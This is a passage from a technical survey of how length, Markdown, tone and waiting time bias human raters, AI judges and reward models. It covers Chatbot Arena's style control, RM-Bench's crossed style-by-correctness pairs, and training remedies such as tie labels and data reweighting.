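*Style Over Substance* crosses length with type of flaw, but no answer has both factual and grammatical errors, so we can't tell whether bad grammar makes people check the facts more carefully or stop reading. Relevance hardly varies, because GPT-4 wrote every answer for the question it appeared with. The study isolates how much correctness counts in an overall preference.

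Wu and Aji tried asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved GPT-4's judgements, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers' judgements. That fits the explanation that the crowd workers had missed the errors, since a separate question about accuracy doesn't help someone who can't tell that a claim is false.

People may judge accuracy better when they can check an answer against a source text. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, analysed existing choices between summaries of the same text and found that invented facts were among the least favoured features, along with excessive brevity and material that strayed from the main point. Their method credits every feature of the winning summary with a win over every feature of the losing one, so when an accurate summary wins and is also fluent, fluency gets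 a win too. The result is a reason to repeat Wu and Aji's experiment with a source text on the screen, but it is not yet evidence that the outcome would differ.

### Confidence in explanations, and AI writing against human writing

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and judge how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

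The researchers also adjusted the explanations to express the model's actual confidence. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Like Hosking and colleagues' results, this suggests that people take tone as evidence of truth. It also complicates the advice to hold tone fixed, because tone is useful information if a model sounds unsure only when it is likely to be wrong. A study that makes every answer equally confident removes that information.

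In a recent study, Zhou and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written fact-checking articles matched for length. About 62% of readers' judgements favoured the AI versions for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Readers said they liked the focused presentation, neutral tone and professional appearance. However, in a separate analysis of the full set of articles, the AI ones expressed less certainty and relied less on evidence and other persuasive strategies.

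The experiment can't show whether presentation made up for thinner content, because each article's content and style came from the same source. A reader who preferred the AI version may have preferred its content or its style. The similar results for all three questions could be a halo effect, or the AI articles could have been better in all three respects.

The other study, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), comes closer to holding content fixed. Miletić and Falk took passages from computational linguistics papers published before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 polish them, using requests that their colleagues and students had used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty specialists read original and polished passages from a set of 200 pairs. They preferred the polished ones, even though they expressed negative views of AI writing.

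This is a one-factor experiment because every passage started with sound content. It shows that polish appeals to both experts and crowd workers, but not whether polish would lead them to accept a weak argument. Requests to improve coherence may also have changed what some passages claimed.

### How much delivery counts beside content

These experiments use different scales, but dividing the effect of delivery by the effect of content makes some of them comparable. The ratios below are calculated from the published averages.

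| Study | What people judged | Change in content | Change in delivery | Delivery / content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ware and Williams | The lecture | 26 or 4 teaching points | Expressive or flat | 1.9 |
| Wood and colleagues | Validity of the message | Strong or weak arguments | 160 or 80 words each | 0.12 |
| Wood and colleagues | Their own opinion of the issue | Same | Same | 1.5 |
| Wu and Aji, crowd | Which answer is better | No errors or several major ones | 100 or 50 words | 1.9 |
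| Wu and Aji, experts | Which answer is better | Same | Same | 0.7 |

Like contamination ratios, they can't be compared between studies that made changes of different sizes. Ware and Williams's students and Wu and Aji's crowd both come out at 1.9 by coincidence. Comparisons within a study mean more because the materials are the same.

In Wood and colleagues' experiment, the same students read the same messages, and the effect of length relative to that of argument strength was about thirteen times as large for their opinions as for their judgements of validity. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on small differences in opinion, but the contrast supports asking raters a narrow question. That may not be enough, though, since unrelated gestures still ranked second in the GENEA gesture challenge when raters were asked a narrow question about fit. Perhaps people can judge the strength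 of an argument more directly than the fit of a gesture.

In Wu and Aji's study, length mattered less to experts than to crowd raters, relative to major errors. It made a larger difference in Elo points among the experts because they were more consistent about everything, so comparing the points alone would have made them look more susceptible to length than the crowd. Marsh and Ware's results suggest that incentives can have a similar effect to expertise, at least when people are able to do the task.

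None of these ratios is for relevance. Hosking and colleagues varied relevance with mismatched responses, but didn't cross the mismatch with style. Rogers and Norton varied both relevance and fluency in their political debate, but left out one combination of the two and asked about the speaker. The crossed design described earlier for the carpet answers would give a ratio for relevance.

### Features tested on people and on models

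Controlled tests with human raters have varied length, grammar, spelling, assertiveness, complexity and lively delivery. Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to test lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery, one at a time. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the effects of tables and emoji from votes on answers that also differed in content. RM-Bench crosses correctness with length and formatting, but it measures only reward models' scores, as do Reber and colleagues' experiments on sentiment.

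Results from models are a poor substitute for results from people. As a judge in Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 took off about 500 points for several major factual errors, ten times as many as the crowd did, and about 610 for bad grammar. It agreed moderately with Claude, the other AI judge (a kappa of 0.51), but hardly at all with the crowd (0.11) or the experts (0.09). This is partly because people were inconsistent, as the crowd and the experts barely agreed with each other either (0.08). Both AI judges date from 2023, and newer ones may weigh errors differently.

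Headings and bold type, the easiest style features to control, still need a crossed test on people.

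## Adjusting existing preference data for length and format

Crossed experiments can isolate the effect of style, but hardly any preference data come from them. Most of the votes used to rank chatbots and train reward models are choices between two models' answers that differ in content, length and layout. Analysts can still estimate afterwards how much length and formatting influenced the votes, and remove that amount from each model's score.

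### Style terms in the Bradley-Terry model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena, and now Arena) did this. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from the difference between two models' scores. LMSYS added a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

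The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The z's are the differences in length, headings, bold type and lists, and each coefficient γ measures how much the corresponding difference sways voters. The analyst estimates the scores and the coefficients together.

LMSYS measures each difference as a share of the total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

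The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but it is larger relative to the lengths of the second pair. LMSYS then rescales the results so that one unit is one standard deviation.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with an equally varied set of rivals, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than theirs. If the standard deviation is 0.25, that could mean 500 tokens against 300. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With a length coefficient of 0.25, removing the effect of length leaves 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155. The adjusted win rate is therefore 1 / [1 + exp(−0.155)] = 54%. This adjustment lowers the model's score by 43 points on the usual leaderboard scale.

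The regression can separate the effect of length from the models' scores because each model's answers vary in length. In this example, the model would win 60% of the time when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the rival's, 54% when the two are equally long, and 48% when it is one standard deviation shorter. If every model wrote at its own fixed length, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether people preferred a model's answers for their length or for other qualities.

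### How the rankings moved

The adjustment changed some models' ranks substantially. The table shows some of the overall ranks that LMSYS reported in August 2024. Models can share a rank. Markdown uses plain-text marks to produce headings, bold type and lists.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
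| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models were tied for sixth place before the adjustment, and afterward they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. Users had complained that GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low, and the adjusted ranking was closer to their impressions. LMSYS started from those complaints, so the closer match isn't independent evidence for the method.

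LMSYS concluded from the coefficients that length matters most and formatting is secondary.

| Style features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient for lists more than triples when the analyst leaves out length. Answers with more list items tend to be longer, so the list coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. This also helps explain why Claude 3 Opus, which must have used less Markdown than its rivals, rises further when the analyst controls for only Markdown than when they control for both Markdown and length.

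When features overlap like this, their combined effect is more trustworthy than any single coefficient. That is often enough for an analyst who only wants adjusted scores, even if the effect is poorly divided among the features. But a developer who concludes from the table that bold type is harmless may be wrong, because the coefficient for length may include the effect of bold type.

### From length to tone

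Arena later added two features to the original four, the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, whose tone was more subdued, rose. The first adjustment had therefore left in a preference for cheerfulness. There is no reason to think the second removed every such preference, since nobody has a complete list of the features that make an answer attractive.

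The tone results also show how adjusting for style can remove differences in appropriateness. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the preference for very negative answers comes from users who type requests like "Roast me" and reward chatbots that comply. An insult is appropriate there, but a single coefficient for negative tone would treat it like rudeness to someone who had asked for help with a tax form.

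Arena still adjusts for style, with some exceptions, and publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as its default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. LMArena's public *Arena-Rank* software includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard, so researchers can run the same analysis on their own votes.

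In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for votes it collects mid-conversation. The first removes a preference for the answer on the left, which is safe because the side of the screen has nothing to do with what an answer says. The second removes an advantage for models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. This is less clear-cut, because an answer written in the same manner as the earlier replies may actually fit the conversation better.

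### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Chatbot Arena's style control had a precedent in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge favored long answers, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Yann Dubois and colleagues' *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a regression to the judge's choices to predict how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

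The length term there has a different shape. As LMSYS describes it, the analyst divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and takes the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. The first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76 to the term, but going from two to three adds only 0.03. The analyst is therefore assuming that once an answer is much longer than the other, making it even longer has little effect on the judge.

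Length-controlled scores can reverse a comparison. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model gets better at picking the best of 64 candidate answers if it is trained on votes from a question-and-answer site before the usual preference data. The scores below are for AlpacaEval, using the largest of their three preference datasets.

| Reward model | Raw score, without → with forum votes | Length-controlled score, without → with forum votes |
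|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 53.2 → 51.0 | 46.2 → 46.3 |
| 72 billion parameters | 65.5 → 66.3 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

Before the adjustment, the extra training appears to hurt the smaller model and slightly help the larger one. After the adjustment, it makes no difference to the smaller model and appears to hurt the larger one. The changes are small enough that some may be noise, but reporting only the adjusted or only the unadjusted results would lead readers to different conclusions.

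### Votes from clinicians

Style control had much less effect on a leaderboard based on clinicians' votes. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians submit their own medical questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. To control for style, the analysis added length, headings, lists, bold type and the presence of citations to the Bradley-Terry model.

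The adjusted and unadjusted scores correlated at 0.96, and Wu and colleagues concluded that style doesn't drive the ranking. It did change some distances. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1139 to 1093 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 882 to 932, so the gap between them shrank from 257 points to 161. With so few votes, each score has a margin of error of around 50 points. (Which model came first after the adjustment is unclear. The text names Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the table of adjusted scores omits that model and has GPT-4o on top.)

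| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 0.63 | 0.30 to 1.01 |
| Lists | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 |
| Length | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| Citations | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Headings | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 |

The interval in the third row is too wide to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that length doesn't meaningfully affect how clinicians perceive quality. It includes both zero and 0.249, Chatbot Arena's coefficient for length measured in nearly the same way. Clinicians may care about length as much as Chatbot Arena's voters do, but 1,571 votes are too few to tell. The answers clinicians preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others.

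In the first two rows, clinicians apparently like bold type a lot and dislike lists, which is odd because chatbots tend to use both in the same answers. The way Wu and colleagues counted may be partly responsible. They counted a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk came before a space, and Markdown closes a bold phrase with two asterisks. If their program counted those characters literally, most bold phrases in the middle of a sentence also counted as list items, while numbered lists didn't count at all. Two features that overlap this much can easily get large coefficients with opposite signs. The adjusted scores may still be sound, but these coefficients would not justify advising doctors' software companies to use more bold and fewer lists.

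### Separating style when testing a reward model

A reward model that ignores length will poorly predict the votes of people who prefer longer answers. To avoid penalising such models, Wang and colleagues combined the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers with the differences in length, headings, bold type and lists. They chose the weights that best predicted the votes in each test set. Every reward model is therefore tested with the best-fitting adjustment for style, whether or not it has learned to reward style itself.

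They measured test loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual choices. Weights fitted to the test votes can't make the loss worse, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The loss improved substantially for votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4, but hardly changed for HelpSteer2, a dataset labelled by trained annotators with written guidelines. Wang and colleagues infer that careful annotation makes labels less sensitive to style. That is plausible and fits the smaller effect of length, relative to errors, among Wu and Aji's experts. But the three datasets also contain different questions and answers, and if HelpSteer2's pairs happen to differ less in length, accounting for style would improve the loss less.

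The adjustment mattered more as the reward models got more training, because they came to rely less on style. Early in training, the models picked the answer people preferred in 82% of forum pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. With more training, the second figure rose and the first held steady. In the Chatbot Arena data, the 72-billion-parameter model looked no better than the 7-billion one until Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, so a developer using the unadjusted results might have concluded that the larger model wasn't worth the money.

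### When the longer answer covers more

The most serious objection to all these adjustments is that an answer's length is often a consequence of how well it fits the request. If someone asks for the causes, symptoms and treatment of gout, an answer that leaves out the treatment will usually be shorter. Among the 153 MedArena votes that came with a reason, the most common reason was depth and detail. An analyst who removes the effect of length also removes part of the credit for detail.

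This can be put in numbers. Suppose that length by itself adds only 0.05 to the log-odds for each standard deviation, and that covering one more part of the question adds 0.40. Suppose also that an answer one standard deviation longer covers half a part more on average. If the analyst doesn't measure coverage, the length coefficient will come out at roughly

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25

The model that won 60% of its comparisons then has an adjusted win rate of 54%. Removing only the 0.05 due to length itself would have given 59%, so most of the adjustment removed real differences in fit.

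The error can also go the other way. The analyst estimates the length coefficient mainly from differences among answers from the same model, then applies it to differences between models. One model may write longer answers to questions that need them, while another is long-winded about everything. The extra length helps users in the first case and may not in the second, but both models lose the same number of points for each standard deviation of length.

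LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right.

Waiting time raises the same question more clearly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and how long each answer took to load. Users preferred slower answers, whereas the developers of compar:IA had feared they would prefer faster ones. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, the leaderboard is right to remove the effect.

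But some models are slow because they work through a problem before answering, which may improve the answer. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh, and the version without it fell from second to fourth. Scale AI also found that thinking helped the Claude models on difficult prompts, though these were rare. Adjusting for loading time could therefore remove some of the benefit of thinking from the rankings, and we can't determine how much from the votes alone.

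The case for adjusting is stronger when a difference has little to do with the model's ability. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often returned answers without Markdown when called through the API. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A developer could have fixed the formatting with a line of instructions, so a user choosing between models has good reason to want its effect removed from the ranking.

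### The same coefficient for every request

An estimate of length's effect can be correct on average and still be wrong for most requests. Suppose an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.50 to the log-odds for essays and nothing for computer code, and half the votes concern each. The analyst will estimate a coefficient of about 0.25. Adjusting with that coefficient takes 43 Elo points from a model whose code is one standard deviation longer, even though the length never helped it, and removes only half of the advantage a model gets from writing long essays.

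Preferences do differ between real requests. The search votes are one example, and MedArena is another. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons its clinicians gave when they had asked for help with documentation, while clarity and presentation made up 60% when they had asked for something to tell a patient. Both percentages are based on small numbers. Preferences also differ between users, and Fradkin and colleagues' estimates for tables and emoji suggest that the average effect can be near zero even when users have strong preferences in opposite directions.

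One remedy is to estimate a separate coefficient for each type of request. Another is to let the coefficients vary by type in a hierarchical model like the one for crossed experiments. Both need more votes, and neither solves the problem of coverage, since a longer answer may be more complete for every type of request.

### Checking the adjustment with edited answers

A small experiment can show how much of the length coefficient is due to length itself. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials for this purpose.

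1. Draw 200 answers at random from the votes behind the leaderboard, so that they cover the usual mixture of requests.
2. Rewrite each one in a short and a long version that make the same claims. The difference should be one standard deviation on the leaderboard's own measure, such as 300 tokens against 500.
3. Compare the claims in the two versions and correct any that differ.
4. Show both versions to people like the leaderboard's voters, in random positions, and ask the leaderboard's own question.

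A coefficient of 0.25 predicts that the long version will win 56% of the time. If the effect of length itself is only 0.05, that version will win 51% of the time. Distinguishing the two rates with 80% power takes about 785 independent votes, or four per answer, and somewhat more if votes on the same answer tend to agree. A platform that collects hundreds of thousands of votes can easily gather that many.

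If the long version wins 51% of the votes, the analyst can refit the leaderboard with the length coefficient fixed at 0.05, which raises the example model's win rate from 54% to 59%. With 785 votes, the coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so the adjusted win rate could be anywhere from 55% to 62%. The leaderboard should show that range.

Adding the detailed long version described earlier, which has useful information in place of padding, would show what the ordinary adjustment removes. The result still depends on what the editors wrote. Their padding may be more tedious than the wordiness of real chatbots, so the analyst should also check how much of the extra length in a sample of long leaderboard answers is repetition.

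The platform could test formatting and waiting time on a small share of live votes by choosing one answer at random and either stripping its headings and bold type or holding back the finished answer for a few seconds. Users would still be judging replies to their own requests. Removing lists and tables needs more care, since a user who asked for a comparison of six phone plans may be right to prefer the answer that still has its table.

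## Testing and training reward models with crossed response pairs

Researchers can score edited answers with a reward model as well as with human raters. A reward model scores each answer independently, so its score isn't affected by having already scored the same advice in different words. Researchers therefore don't need to divide the versions among many raters, and can score the full grid of versions for every prompt.

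### Nine comparisons for every prompt

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts: 129 from general chat, 228 on code, 529 on mathematics and 441 on safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers had it insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered the same question several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the right answer refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

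A reward model can give right and wrong answers nearly the same score. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "superposition", and the wrong one says "entanglement". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A third version, with the same mistake and a few more words, scored 4.66.

GPT-4o's original answers were long and formatted in Markdown. Liu and colleagues had it strip the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. Pairing the three versions of the right answer with the three versions of the wrong answer gives nine comparisons, which they group by whether style favours the right answer or the wrong one.

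| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Right, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right, formatted | easy | easy | normal |

A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the right answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Here are three of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
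|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average of all, and on the hard cells it did worse than a coin toss. The additive model from the gloss experiments gives a rough idea of how much style counted. With styles equal, correctness is worth z(0.747) = 0.67. Half the distance between the easy and hard scores, [z(0.890) − z(0.466)] / 2 = 0.66, is the average value of having the more elaborate style. So looking better was worth about as much as being right. (The calculation pools very different domains. On the hard cells for mathematics, the Skywork model scored only 28.4%.)

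SOLAR has the opposite problem. It scores higher when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, which suggests a bias toward short, plain answers. A high score on the hard cells therefore doesn't prove that a reward model ignores style, because the easy and hard scores have to be close together.

### Scores in 2026

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, as a judge on RM-Bench. It averaged 79.5%, and 87.8% with evaluation guidelines that the same model had written from 50 to 100 example cases in each domain. The paper doesn't report the hard cells separately, but even if the judge with guidelines scored 100% on the easy and normal cells, it must have got at least 3 × 87.8 − 200 = 63% of the hard ones right. The judge had an advantage over the reward models of 2024 because it saw both answers side by side, while they scored each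 answer alone.

Small reward models of the older kind have improved less. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) redesigns the part of a reward model that condenses a whole answer into one score. Its best version averaged 71.1%, with 43.0% on the hard cells. Applying the redesign to a smaller base model, Phi-3.5-mini, raised the average from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered the hard score from 34.7% to 21.1%. A developer who compared only the averages would have chosen the redesigned model, which relies more on style.

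Another approach is to use more and better training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs is the most resistant to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

### What the nine cells leave uncontrolled

RM-Bench mostly varies correctness, not relevance. In chat, code and mathematics, the wrong answer addresses the question but contains an error. Only 157 of the safety prompts come close to testing appropriateness, because their wrong response refuses a reasonable request. A version that tested appropriateness would replace the wrong answer with a correct answer to a related question, again in all three styles.

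The styles also differ in content. In chat, the right answers average 351 tokens in the detailed version and 40 in the concise one. A summary a ninth as long has to leave something out, so a reward model that scores a detailed wrong answer above a concise right one may be rewarding true and useful material as well as padding. A summary of a wrong answer may also omit the sentence that contained the error, so that the answer is no longer wrong. Even removing Markdown changed more than the formatting. The right answers on safety shrank from 385 tokens to 172, and headings and asterisks can hardly have made up more than half of the text.

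The normal cells, which are meant to compare responses in the same style, have a smaller flaw. In chat, wrong answers are longer on average than right ones, at 406 tokens versus 351 in the detailed version and 489 versus 423 in the formatted version. A reward model that scores longer responses higher therefore loses points in the normal cells too, and one that scores shorter responses higher gains some. In code and mathematics, the average lengths differ by at most about 3%, so those normal scores are more reliable.

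### People and reward models on the same pairs

RM-Bench has no human ratings, so it can't show whether a reward model gives style more weight than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison by giving people and models the same edited pairs of answers. One answer in each pair had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, and three AI judges.

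The reward models chose the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists about as much as the reward models did, so the higher figure for lists does not show a worse bias. On the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters more than half the time, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five features.

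Disagreement is hard to interpret, though. People split about evenly on flattery, so a reward model that chose the flattering answer at random half the time would match their overall rate but still disagree with them on half the pairs. The difference between how often the model and the people choose the edited answer is a clearer measure, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points for the reward models.

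Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time; for list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Training had apparently amplified a slight preference in the data into a strong one in the model. This makes some sense, because jargon is easier to detect than accuracy and predicted the winner slightly better than chance.

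### Marking the styled answer as the loser

The obvious remedy is to add training pairs in which style doesn't predict the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues went further and added pairs in which it predicts the loser. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the original winner as the winner. They mixed in some ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further on the result. (Researchers call such edited examples *counterfactual*, because they show what an answer would have looked like with one thing changed.)

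The average difference between the models' and people's choice rates fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had chosen responses with lists no more often than people did, and flattering responses less often, so training them against both features increased the disagreement. The method helps only when a model starts out choosing responses with a feature too often.

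### Labelling pairs as ties

If a feature shouldn't matter, the accurate label for two answers that differ only in that feature is a tie. During training, the researcher treats each answer as the winner half the time. Write m for the difference between the two scores and σ(m) = 1/[1 + exp(−m)] for the Bradley-Terry chance that the first answer wins. The quantity to minimise is then

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

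The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1, and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the scores together.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why collecting more ordinary votes wouldn't have the same effect. In a simplified model of preference training, an irrelevant feature can gain influence either because winners have more of it on average or because it correlates with something that does make answers better, as length correlates with coverage. Both are properties of the population the votes come from, so even unlimited data wouldn't remove them. Ties break both links, because the feature varies while the content stays the same and neither version wins more often.

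Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, so Moya and colleagues suggest choosing the ties on which the current model's scores differ most. They tested this rule on a small language model that they trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age were associated with the better hotel in training but with the worse one in the test. In the other, safe answers had more emoji than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test.

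| 500 ties added | Hotels | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Chosen by largest score difference | 92.1% | 68.4% |

In these artificial tasks, the researchers knew exactly which features were irrelevant and could change them with a program. With ordinary text, someone has to create the tied pairs, and a pair is no longer tied if editing removes a qualification from one of the answers.

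### Pairs that differ only in content

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) creates ties without rewriting style and combines them with pairs meant to differ only in content.

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for the question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites the better answer to be worse on one of these, or the worse answer to be better on one, and changes as little else as it can. The answer with the better content is labelled as the winner.
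3. The researchers put pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The third step uses mismatching to train the reward model. Neither answer suits the new question, so if the model still scores one higher, the reason is probably something other than fit. This step also limits the damage from imperfect rewriting. If the language model made an answer longer while making it clearer, the same pair can be reused under the unrelated question and labeled a tie, so that the extra length is not rewarded there.

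With a 9-billion-parameter base model, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. Most of the gain was on safety and reasoning, and accuracy on easy chat questions fell slightly. An earlier method, *RRM* (2024), reached 82.5%. It also adds training pairs to separate "contextual signals" from "context-free artifacts", a distinction close to that between fit and surface quality.

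These ties are limited because they all come from the bottom row of the grid, where neither answer fits the question. A reward model could learn to ignore style when both answers are irrelevant but still reward it when both are relevant. Srivastava and colleagues' comparisons give some reason for concern. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. But on a test of whether rankings survive changes that preserve meaning, the best ties were made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content, so that both answered the question. Using both kinds would cover more of the grid, although their equal mixture of the two did not come first on either test.

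### Reweighting the pairs already collected

Wang and colleagues' method, *patterning*, changes how much each existing pair counts rather than adding new pairs. It does this using each pair's *susceptibility*, an estimate of how the model's performance on some test would change if that pair counted for more.

They first train a reward model in the usual way, here on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then make small random changes to its parameters to produce many slightly different versions that still fit the training data well. These versions vary in how well they do on the hard cells of RM-Bench and on each training pair. If the versions that do well on a particular pair also tend to do well on the hard cells, giving that pair more weight should improve the hard score. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the loss (a measure of error) on the training pair and the loss on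 the cells. They calculate it for every training pair and each group of cells.

Next they set a target. They want the hard loss to fall and the easy loss to *rise*, since a model that stops using style must lose the help it got from style on the easy cells. They work out the smallest set of changes s that should move the losses in this direction, and give training pair j the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α sⱼ

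where α sets the strength of the intervention. About 5% of the weights come out negative, and for those pairs they swap the winner and the loser. Finally, they train a new reward model on the reweighted data.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The average barely changes, which again shows how little it reflects style. On the additive scale used above for the Skywork model, the value of style drops from 0.67 to 0.23, while that of correctness drops only from 0.54 to 0.50.

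The chat results are more puzzling. After reweighting, the easy and hard scores are almost identical, at 65.5% and 65.9%, so style no longer favours either side on average. But the normal score is 74.3%, whereas a model that ignored style should do equally well in all three groups. Style may still sway the reward model towards the elaborate answer on some prompts and the plain one on others. Or comparing a summary with a full answer may be harder than comparing two summaries.

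These gains come from the same benchmark that supplied the target, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. On RewardBench 2, which has different questions, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, and even that test wasn't fully independent because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but the weights can be reused. Without new estimates, they raised the hard score by 16.0 points for a smaller model from the same family and 13.6 for a larger one, but only 2.8 for a model from a different family.

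### Does the trained model improve?

Even if a reward model does better on crossed pairs, a language model trained with it might still pad its answers. Training reinforces whatever responses score highly, and some may do so because of a weakness in the reward model that no test pair reveals.

Liu and colleagues studied four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different source, and the four language models trained with them under identical settings. The reward models with higher hard scores in chat produced language models whose results depended less on length and Markdown. This is encouraging, but there were only four reward models, and their sources of preference data differed in much besides style.

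They also compared RM-Bench scores with the language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Those p-values correspond to about 12 data points, which would be four models on three kinds of task. Results from the same model aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.07 suggests. Liu and colleagues also used the hard score for mathematics and safety but the normal score for code, because they argue that code answers tend to share one format. That argument is reasonable, but making such choices after seeing the data can raise a correlation.

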